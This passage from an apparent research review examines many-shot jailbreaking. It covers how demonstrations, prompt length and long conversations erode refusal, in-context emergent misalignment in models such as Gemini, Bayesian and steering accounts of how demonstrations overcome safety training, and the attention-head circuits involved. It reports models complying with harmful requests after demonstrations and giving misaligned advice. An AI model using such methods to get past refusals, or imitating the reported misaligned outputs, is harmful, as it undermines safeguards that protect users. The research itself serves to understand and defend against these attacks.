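Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length mattered more than content in their tests. This seems to contradict Dai and Patel, who found that content had large effects when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Both studies included Llama 3.1 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

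The most important difference is that Kim and colleagues' main experiments included a hostile instruction that pushed the model to misbehave, while Dai and Patel describe no such instruction. This instruction encourages compliance independently of the demonstrations. The content of the demonstrations may then add little, and length could matter because it changes the relative influence of the instruction and the model's safety training. The finding therefore addresses a different question from what a model learns from demonstrations alone.

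When Kim and colleagues used a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompts approached the longest length tested, about 128,000 tokens. Dai and Patel's prompts were shorter. They cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them would contain at most about 64,000 tokens, at the usual four or so characters per token. Both findings may therefore hold for the prompt lengths each study tested.

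The two teams also chose their test requests differently. Kim and colleagues used 50, so each counts for two percentage points, and kept only requests that several models refused under the neutral instruction. Dai and Patel used 1,404, including some that the models answered even without demonstrations. The larger set gives more precise rates, but the smaller one better isolates requests that models normally refuse.

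Dai and Patel's regression can also be used to test whether a longer prompt weakens refusal regardless of its content, although they didn't design it for that. If it did, adding harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones would raise compliance. Instead, compliance fell in Llama and Gemma, stayed about the same in OLMo, and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. Length also can't explain why Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its responses after only about 8 demonstrations.

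Prompt length may still contribute near the limit of what a model can process. But it is a poor explanation for the many-shot effect, which appears in much shorter prompts.

### Long documents, agents and conversations

Experiments with no demonstrations also isolate the effect of length. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed an openly stated harmful request inside other text. As the text grew to 64,000 tokens, the average rate of safe responses across 15 models fell only from 100% to 95%, although Gemini-3-flash's rate fell to 55%.

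Long contexts can make models refuse less without making them more helpful with harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues ran their padding experiments on agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps using tools such as web search, and also scored how much of each task the agents completed. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast refused much less, but it had also mostly stopped working, as its score fell to zero on harmless tasks and dropped steeply on harmful ones.

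GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, and its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 come closest to supporting the context-length account. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks, but its refusals jumped near its maximum context length.

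Long context can also make a model decline questions that aren't harmful. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku refused to answer questions based on a false premise 0% of the time with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% of the time with 128,000. A rise in refusals in a long prompt therefore may not come from the process that recognises harm, and a fall may not either if the model has lost track of the task.

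Unlike padding, conversations contain the model's own earlier replies. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), all the models tested became substantially more likely to comply when a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim after an initial refusal. Some conversations reached a depth of 101 steps. As the conversations went on, a classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, but the model's responses kept getting less safe.

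If the model reacted only to the latest message, safer messages should have led to safer responses. The study suggests that once a model has begun to go along with a harmful aim, its own replies may reinforce the pattern, as demonstrations would. This is plausible and would make many-shot prompting relevant to ordinary use. It remains unproven, because a user may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly through messages that look safe to a classifier. A direct test would be to replace the model's earlier replies with refusals while keeping the user's messages.

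OpenAI has reported a similar problem in real conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a 2025 post about users in distress, it acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may respond properly when a user first mentions a risk but badly after many more messages. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates meant to help the model recognise risks that emerge over time. The posts can't show whether length, content or the model's own replies are responsible, because all three change together in real conversations.

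### Narrow bad examples and broad misalignment

If demonstrations change what kind of character the model takes the assistant to be, the effects should extend beyond the demonstrated behaviour. Researchers first saw a similar effect in fine-tuning, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in the prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights, and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

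Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated which features of the prompt produce the effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers about either personal finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions, many about unrelated subjects such as philosophy or creative writing. Another model judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned. Two human raters checked 320 of the answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The final human verdicts matched the judge's 96.9% of the time.

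After demonstrations of reckless financial answers, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. When the prompt presented those same demonstration answers as excerpts from documents, the rate was 0.6%. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples for each subject. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime, with rates of 28.6% and 1.1% for finance. In one case, a person who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for advice, and Gemini recommended cutting off friends and family at home.

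A further experiment kept one set of eight financial answers and changed only how the prompt presented them.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Excerpts from documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
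| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Excerpts from documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Harmful text has to appear as behaviour for Gemini to continue before it changes how the model behaves. Including it in the context is not enough, even as questions and answers. The content also has to be harmful, because the instruction to continue produced no misaligned responses when the documents contained safe advice of the same length.

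These results count against the idea that harmful text weakens safety just by being in the prompt. They fit latent inference better, because a document about reckless investing is evidence about its author, while a demonstrated reply is evidence about how the assistant in this conversation talks. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also produce a rise when the prompt tells the model to continue the pattern. Demonstrations without that instruction are therefore more informative.

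Prompts that described a misaligned persona but contained no examples give some support to the character account. The financial version of this description led to misaligned responses 68.8% of the time, about as often as the harmful documents with an instruction to continue. Examples may be one of several ways to specify a character, and other researchers have found directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. But similar behaviour doesn't prove that the model made the same inference in both cases. The study reports no reasoning traces (the text that some models write before answering), which might have shown whether Gemini described itself as playing a reckless adviser.

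The type of message containing the examples also affects how some models respond. Liu and colleagues placed the same answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, then asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini did so about equally in both cases. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when financial advice appeared in the assistant's turns, but only 1.0% of the time when it appeared in a tool's output. Grok apparently uses its own past replies as a guide to how it should behave, but treats a tool's output as information.

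In many models, examples produced little or no broad misalignment. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. But the tests of those last three had only 32 responses per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, close to the 10.9% that Grok showed after financial demonstrations. The evidence for no effect is stronger for the open Qwen and Mistral models, some of which received up to 128 demonstrations. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

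More demonstrations didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini either. After financial examples, its rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight demonstrations, 27.4% with 16, and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Many-shot prompting shows the opposite trend. If Gemini simply treated each reckless reply as further evidence that the assistant was reckless, the rate should have risen or levelled off. Gemini may detect a problem more easily in a long series of bad answers. But Liu and colleagues used only one series of examples in this test, so the result could be due to those particular examples.

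Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that barely reacted to harmful demonstrations in Dai and Patel's study. When explicitly instructed to continue, it gave misaligned responses 20.3% of the time. They found a direction in its internal vectors that was most active when harmful content and the instruction occurred together. Weakening that direction reduced misaligned responses to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but altering random directions gave rates between 6% and 22%. There is therefore no good evidence that the direction causes the behaviour it accompanies.

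The broad transfer in Gemini seems inconsistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that narrow demonstrations about discrimination did not carry over to requests about deception. However, the two studies used different models and different kinds of test question. Liu and colleagues mostly asked harmless questions, which give a model no reason to refuse, so a change in the assistant's apparent character could affect the answers directly. A request for help with deception triggers refusal, and the same change in character may not be enough to overcome it. If so, a model can infer that the assistant has a worse character and still refuse harmful requests. Asking one model both kinds of question after the same narrow demonstrations would test this explanation.

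## The Bayesian account: examples as evidence about what is being continued

Several results of the context experiments make sense if a model treats the conversation so far as evidence about who is speaking. The latent-inference account formalises this idea. In this account, the model starts with a prior probability for each task or speaker it might be continuing, and each demonstration updates those probabilities according to Bayes' theorem. This leads to predictions about how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's behaviour.

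### How predicting text could lead to inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues asked why a model trained only to predict the next token can learn a task from examples. Their answer starts from the consistent form of ordinary documents. A short encyclopaedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognises this form early will predict the rest of the page better, so pretraining strengthens its ability to recognise such forms. Xie and colleagues call the hidden form a latent concept.

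The same ability works on a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". In the Bayesian account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

As the examples accumulate, P(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that fits them, and the model predicts as if it knew the task. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this account was the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

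Real documents rarely look like prompts. Biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence about the kind of document. Xie and colleagues studied text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. They proved that the model's prediction approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer examples meet this condition more easily.

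The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining text perfectly and that the demonstrated concept occurs in that text. The second assumption is plausible for harmful compliance, because the internet contains many people who will answer anything. But the proof covers only pretrained models, and safety training changes the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five such processes. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single process or had random transitions between tokens. It also failed on prompts from five processes that weren't in the training text. These toy models could only select among concepts they already had. If large models work the same way, harmful demonstrations lead the model to imitate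 a kind of speaker it learned in pretraining, rather than teach it a new one.

### The two-speaker case

The arithmetic is simplest with two possible speakers, the usual assistant and one who complies with everything. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each speaker after the model has read the demonstrations:

P(speaker | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | speaker) · P(speaker) / P(demonstrations)

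Dividing the equation for the compliant speaker by the one for the usual assistant cancels P(demonstrations). This leaves the odds, which are the probability of the compliant speaker divided by the probability of the usual assistant. If the demonstrations are independent once the speaker is known, each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, r. This ratio is the probability of the demonstration from the compliant speaker divided by its probability from the usual assistant. If r is the same for every demonstration, then:

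odds after n demonstrations = prior odds · r^n

log odds after n demonstrations = log prior odds + n · log r

The odds become even when n equals log(1 / prior odds) / log r. The table shows how the probability of the compliant speaker grows from two priors, using an invented likelihood ratio of 2.

| Demonstrations | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
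| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 97% | 3% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Going from odds of one in a million to even odds takes about 20 demonstrations, and going from one in a billion takes about 30. Every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but nearly all of the visible change happens over about ten of them.

### A theorem about long prompts

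Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used similar reasoning to prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour to which a model gives some probability. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = w · P(ill-behaved) + (1 − w) · P(well-behaved)

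The weight w is the prior probability of the ill-behaved component. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The components must also be distinguishable, which means that each further sentence from the ill-behaved component raises the log odds in its favour by more than some fixed amount d, on average. The theorem then guarantees that a prompt of the following length exists:

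number of sentences = (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

After this prompt, the model's expected score is at most ε above the highest expected score that the ill-behaved component can have. The formula also works with whole demonstrations in place of sentences. With the invented numbers from the two-speaker case (w of one in a million and d of log 2) and an ε of 0.1, the prompt needs about 25 demonstrations. This is slightly more than the 20 needed for even odds, because the ill-behaved component has to dominate.

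The theorem requires w to be greater than zero. This is a mild assumption, since training that makes a behaviour rare seldom makes it impossible. The theorem also requires d to stay constant as the prompt grows. If later sentences provide less evidence than earlier ones, the required length may no longer depend on the logarithm of the prior.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the ill-behaved component keeps misbehaving after every possible prompt. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but neither part has to be this persistent. Developers could train a model to refuse even after a long series of harmful demonstrations. If that training left no component that kept complying, the theorem would not apply. This may have happened with GPT-OSS-20B, though nobody has shown it.

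Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on the agreeableness of Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a substitute for the ill-behaved component. They estimated that about three sentences of the copy's text would change the original model's behaviour, and the measured number was similar.

They also estimated that d was about five times smaller in the pretrained version of the model, and conjectured from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. The first effect would lengthen the required prompt, and the second would shorten it.

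One of their estimates creates a problem for the simple account. They put d at about 20 for the disagreeable text, which is a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 million per sentence. At that rate, little more than one sentence would overcome prior odds of one in a billion. Yet five demonstrations did not work on Claude 2.0 in Anil and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differ, but the gap is large. If models do update on demonstrations, they seem to use far less evidence than the text contains.

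### Additive and multiplicative costs

Suppose that safety training makes the compliant speaker a thousand times less probable and changes nothing else. If each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 2, reaching a given chance of compliance then takes about ten more demonstrations, since 2^10 is about 1,000. The increase is the same whether the target is a 10% or a 90% chance.

Under a power law, a higher starting NLL multiplies the number of examples needed. The next table compares the two rules from the same two starting points (NLLs of 13.8 and 20.7). It assumes that the compliant speaker always gives the demonstrated answer, that the usual assistant never does, and that the power law has an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

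| Probability of compliance | Constant evidence, one in a million | Constant evidence, one in a billion | Power law, start at 13.8 | Power law, start at 20.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 27 | 36 | 81 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 400 | 900 |
| 90% | 23 | 33 | 17,000 | 39,000 |

Under the power law, the number of demonstrations grows by a factor of 2.25 in every row. A fixed addition of ten demonstrations, by contrast, fits easily in a long context window.

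To tell the two rules apart, researchers could take two versions of one model that differ in how likely they are to comply before seeing any demonstrations, and measure NLL at many prompt lengths. The effect is additive if the less compliant version needs a fixed number of extra demonstrations to reach any given NLL, and multiplicative if it needs a fixed multiple of the other version's demonstrations. Probabilities close to 0% and 100% are the most useful, because the two rules differ most in how they approach certainty. If each demonstration provides the same amount of evidence, NLL eventually falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

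Anil and colleagues found that NLL on yes/no personality questions fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot over several orders of magnitude, which seems to favour the power law. However, they averaged NLL over many questions. If each question has its own prior and likelihood ratio, the average can fall far more slowly than most of the individual curves and can even look like a power law. Curves for single questions would therefore test constant evidence better.

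### A scaling law with a prior

Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula that they could compare directly with the power law. They assume that each task gives a fixed probability p to a demonstrated example. After n identical, independent examples, a task with prior ρ has a weight proportional to ρ · p^n. The predicted probability of the next example is the average of p over all the tasks, using these weights. With two tasks, the law is:

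P(next example) = (ρ₁ · p₁^(En+1) + ρ₂ · p₂^(En+1)) / (ρ₁ · p₁^(En) + ρ₂ · p₂^(En))

Task 1 is the demonstrated task and task 2 stands for the alternatives. The coefficient E, the efficiency of in-context learning, measures how much evidence the model takes from each example. An exact Bayesian learner would have an E of 1. Arora and colleagues added this coefficient because real examples contain several tokens and are not equally informative.

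Suppose that p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.4, E is 1 and the prior odds of task 1 are one in a million. The likelihood ratio is again 2. The probability of the demonstrated response starts at 40%, passes 60% after about 20 examples and levels off at 80%. If E were 0.5, reaching 60% would take about 40 examples.

Each parameter corresponds to something different that safety training might change. A lower prior delays the rise, but enough demonstrations can fully overcome it. A lower E makes the model learn more slowly from each example. A lower p₁ reduces the level that the curve eventually reaches, and demonstrations cannot fully overcome this.

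Arora and colleagues trained toy transformers on text drawn equally from five hidden Markov models like those of Xie and colleagues. Because the true priors were known, the experiment was a useful check on whether the fitted parameters mean anything. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and efficiency generally rose with the length of the examples.

The Bayesian law fitted the complete curves no better than the other laws but extrapolated best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. In a second set of models, all trained for the same number of steps, the Bayesian law's error was 0.047 and the power law's was 0.073.

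The advantage in extrapolation is encouraging for the Bayesian account, but it depends on a modelling choice as well as on Bayes' theorem. The original law has 31 parameters for five processes, and it extrapolated worst of all, with an error of 0.182. Arora and colleagues therefore made some of the probabilities equal, which reduced the number of parameters to 16, close to the power law's 15. Their preferred version produced the error of 0.049, but another version with 16 parameters had an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law.

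They then trained the toy models to favour one of the five processes. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, which shifted abruptly to the favoured process after a certain amount of training. Larger models needed more training for this shift. Preference optimisation instead lowered the per-example probabilities of all five processes, including the favoured one. It also distorted the learning curves, so all four laws fitted them less well.

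On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the laws' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, about six times as large as on the toy models. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian law to interpret Llama 3.1 8B's safety training as mostly lowering the prior, but they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. That caution seems right, since the other laws fitted about as well.

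### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues looked for something inside the model that corresponds to the prior. They used activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors directly. They averaged the vectors at one layer over examples of a behaviour, subtracted the average over contrasting examples, and added the resulting direction to the residual stream with a chosen strength.

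They propose that steering changes the model's prior and that demonstrations provide evidence. The two effects then add up on the scale of log odds:

log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

The strength of the steering is m, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. b is the log prior odds without steering, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ sets the strength of their evidence. If α is zero, every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, as in the two-speaker case. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so 100 demonstrations provide ten times as much evidence as one.

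This discount doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. Bigelow and colleagues derive it by assuming that the NLL of each further example falls as a power law, as earlier research had found. Because their model assumes the power law, its good fit is not independent evidence against that law.

The formula leads to three predictions. The probability of the behaviour should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows. It should also follow an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Finally, the odds should become even at a predictable number of demonstrations:

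N* = (−(a · m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about personality. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The team tried 33 steering strengths with up to 128 examples, and used 100 random sequences of examples for each combination of steering strength and number of examples.

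All three predictions held within a moderate range of steering strengths. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on average. For N*, the correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B learned from fewer examples than the 8B model, but the formula predicted its probabilities equally well.

These correlations are impressive, but the test was easier than it may sound. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the parameters on some steering strengths and predicted the results for other, often very similar, strengths. They did not predict results for one personality trait from another, or for one model from another. They also fitted averages over many prompts, so the formula may not describe how the model processes any single prompt.

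The formula also worked when Llama was given a harmless task, classifying the sentiment of financial sentences with swapped labels. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personality questions. The same formula therefore describes harmful and harmless learning in one safety-trained model, as expected under the shared-circuit hypothesis, but its parameters were fitted separately for each task.

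### How the discount changes the cost

With the discount, lowering the prior by a given factor also no longer raises the number of demonstrations needed by a fixed amount. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1.38, reaching even odds takes 100 demonstrations from a prior of one in a million and 225 from a prior of one in a billion. A fixed amount of extra evidence still makes up for the lower prior, but each further demonstration supplies less of it. Data that support this formula therefore don't support the claim that ten more demonstrations would always be enough.

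The discount also affects whether a low prior could explain the low compliance of GPT-OSS-20B. With a constant likelihood ratio of 2, resisting 128 harmful demonstrations would require prior odds below one in 10^38, which is implausible. The model would more likely be treating the demonstrations as almost no evidence. But if the first demonstration still doubles the odds and α is 0.5, prior odds below about one in 2,500 would be enough, so a low prior would be a reasonable explanation.

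### Order, mixtures and departures from Bayes' theorem

The simple formulas treat demonstrations as identical and independent, so order can't affect their predictions. But in Dai and Patel's experiments, reordering the demonstrations changed Gemma's compliance by 35 percentage points. Order also mattered in Xie and colleagues' toy models, whose accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between arrangements of the same four examples.

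Order effects are compatible with Bayesian inference if the model assumes that the speaker may change during a conversation. It should then give more weight to recent turns, because older ones may come from somebody else. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a parameter for how often the speaker changes, estimating it from some orderings of the examples, and using it to predict the results for other orderings.

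The Bayesian account accommodates dilution more easily. A harmless demonstration can have a likelihood ratio below 1 if ordinary exchanges are more typical of the usual assistant. If each harmless demonstration multiplied the odds by 0.9 and each harmful one doubled them, about seven harmless demonstrations would cancel out one harmful one. Wolf and colleagues had already proved a similar result, that the prompt length that guarantees misbehaviour grows with the amount of well-behaved text before it, which in a conversation includes the model's own good replies.

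Making these additions after seeing the results is risky, because a Bayesian model can reproduce almost any pattern of behaviour if its priors and likelihood ratios are chosen freely enough. A more demanding test uses a property that every Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior. When the order of the data carries no information, the learner can't expect its own predictions to move in a particular direction.

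A learner who begins with no opinion about a bent coin and sees two heads and one tail should give the next toss a 60% chance of heads. After another head, its forecast would rise to 66.7%, and after a tail it would fall to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 60%, the same as the current forecast. This equality is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that Falck and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models violate this property and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian.

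That result is a serious objection to the claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they behave approximately like Bayesian learners, which is all that Arora and colleagues suggest. An approximation can still predict roughly how many demonstrations a model needs, but it gives less reason to expect that the model stores a probability for each possible speaker in its internal vectors.

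### Whether the model represents a belief

Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiments come closest to showing that such a probability exists. The answer that matched the personality trait was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a direction that only made one of these words more likely could not have produced the results. Steering must have affected something connected with the meaning of the questions.

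The experiments don't establish that steering changes a prior. The formula only adds its terms together, so a · m could equally represent extra evidence, or a lower threshold for acting on an unchanged belief. Bigelow and colleagues call this term a prior because the shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, which is a sensible interpretation.

Some of Bigelow and colleagues' other findings don't fit the idea of one internal scale for belief. With very strong steering, the model's answers approached an even split between "yes" and "no", even after long series of demonstrations. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Directions calculated from prompts with several demonstrations also differed considerably from those calculated from prompts with none. They should have been more alike if demonstrations and steering moved the model along the same direction. When scaled to the same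 length, the directions from prompts with demonstrations also had a weaker effect, which Bigelow and colleagues could not explain.

The personality questions also don't involve harmful requests, so these experiments don't show how a changed belief about the speaker would overcome refusal. The formula would fit equally well if the demonstrations instead weakened the refusal signal at the same rate.

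## The circuits that carry a demonstrated task

Researchers have worked out much of how a model picks up a harmless task, such as translating a word or naming a capital city, from demonstrations in its prompt. Information about each demonstration gathers at its last token, and a small set of attention heads reads those tokens. The heads then write a vector at the end of the prompt, and this vector makes later layers perform the task. If the shared-circuit hypothesis is right, the same circuit should also carry compliance when the demonstrations show an assistant answering harmful requests.

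### Copying with induction heads

Induction heads were the earliest candidate for the circuits that carry a demonstrated task. In an example from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again. At the second "vintage", an induction head attends to "cars", the word that followed the first one, and predicts it again.

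The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. At first, the vector at "cars" contains nothing about the word before it, so the induction head cannot find that position. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position. The vector at "cars" then also records that "vintage" came before, and the induction head can find the position by that record. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

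*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the main case that induction heads drive in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measures how well a model uses context in general, which turned out to differ from how well it learns a task from examples.

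Literal copying can't explain how a model performs most demonstrated tasks. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Kenya with Nairobi and ends with Japan, the model can't copy "Tokyo" because the word isn't in the prompt. Likewise, the answer to a new harmful request isn't in the prompt, although a typical opening phrase may be.

### Replacing the demonstrations with a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector. One of their prompts paired "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", and the model had to complete "Corn →" with "Yellow". They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the recorded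 one. The model's only information about the task was that vector, which it had computed without seeing "Corn".

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the full prompt. Without demonstrations or the vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The replacement worked best at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, despite their different sizes.

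Hendel and colleagues also gave a model demonstrations of one task while inserting the vector for another. When the demonstrations changed verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when the prompt demonstrated a different task.

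Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that write this information. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and restored one head's recorded output at a time:

effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

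A few heads mattered much more than the rest. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 attention heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten with the largest effects. These heads attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. The researchers summed the heads' average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector, then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

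| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations. The vector also worked outside the format it came from. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed an ordinary sentence about a word's meaning with the word's opposite 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. Adding a vector in the last layers had little effect, so the vector seems to trigger a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than simply making certain output words more likely.

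These interventions are strong evidence because they change the model's behaviour directly. But the models had not been trained to refuse, and Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers, while a harmful response may run to several paragraphs. A vector could still matter a lot if it determined how the response began, since a response that begins by complying often continues that way.

### How the two kinds of head divide the work

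In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions. For induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' method.

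In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score had no overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. However, heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads had often removed some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

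The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on tasks of this kind but chose induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Using different tasks to select and test the heads reduces this bias but does not remove it. Even so, the small effect of removing induction heads is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are the main mechanism for learning tasks.

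Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

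On the older measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The NLL of a long harmful response may likewise fall partly because induction heads copy vocabulary and phrasing from the demonstrations. Whether the model complies at all is more like a task, which function-vector heads would carry. NLL and compliance rates could therefore depend on different heads. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would fit Dai and Patel's finding that Llama often copied the demonstrated format while refusing.

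### How the examples combine

The simplest circuit would process each demonstration separately and then combine the results. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They blocked every path between parts of the prompt except those the circuit needs. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capital cities.

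The missing paths ran between demonstrations. In the lower layers, each demonstration's vector picks up information from earlier demonstrations, especially the one just before it. Heads in the middle and upper layers then combine these vectors at the end of the prompt. Circuits with both steps recovered at least 90% of the model's performance on ten-demonstration prompts, and also did so in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

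Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the vectors passing from the demonstrated answers to the end of the prompt with vectors from other examples of the same task. The model still performed well, but it mostly failed when the replacement vectors came from examples that paired inputs and outputs at random. The vectors therefore carried the relationship between input and output rather than the particular words. If harmful compliance works the same way, the vectors carry something like "requests receive answers" to the end of the prompt, rather than the content of any demonstrated answer.

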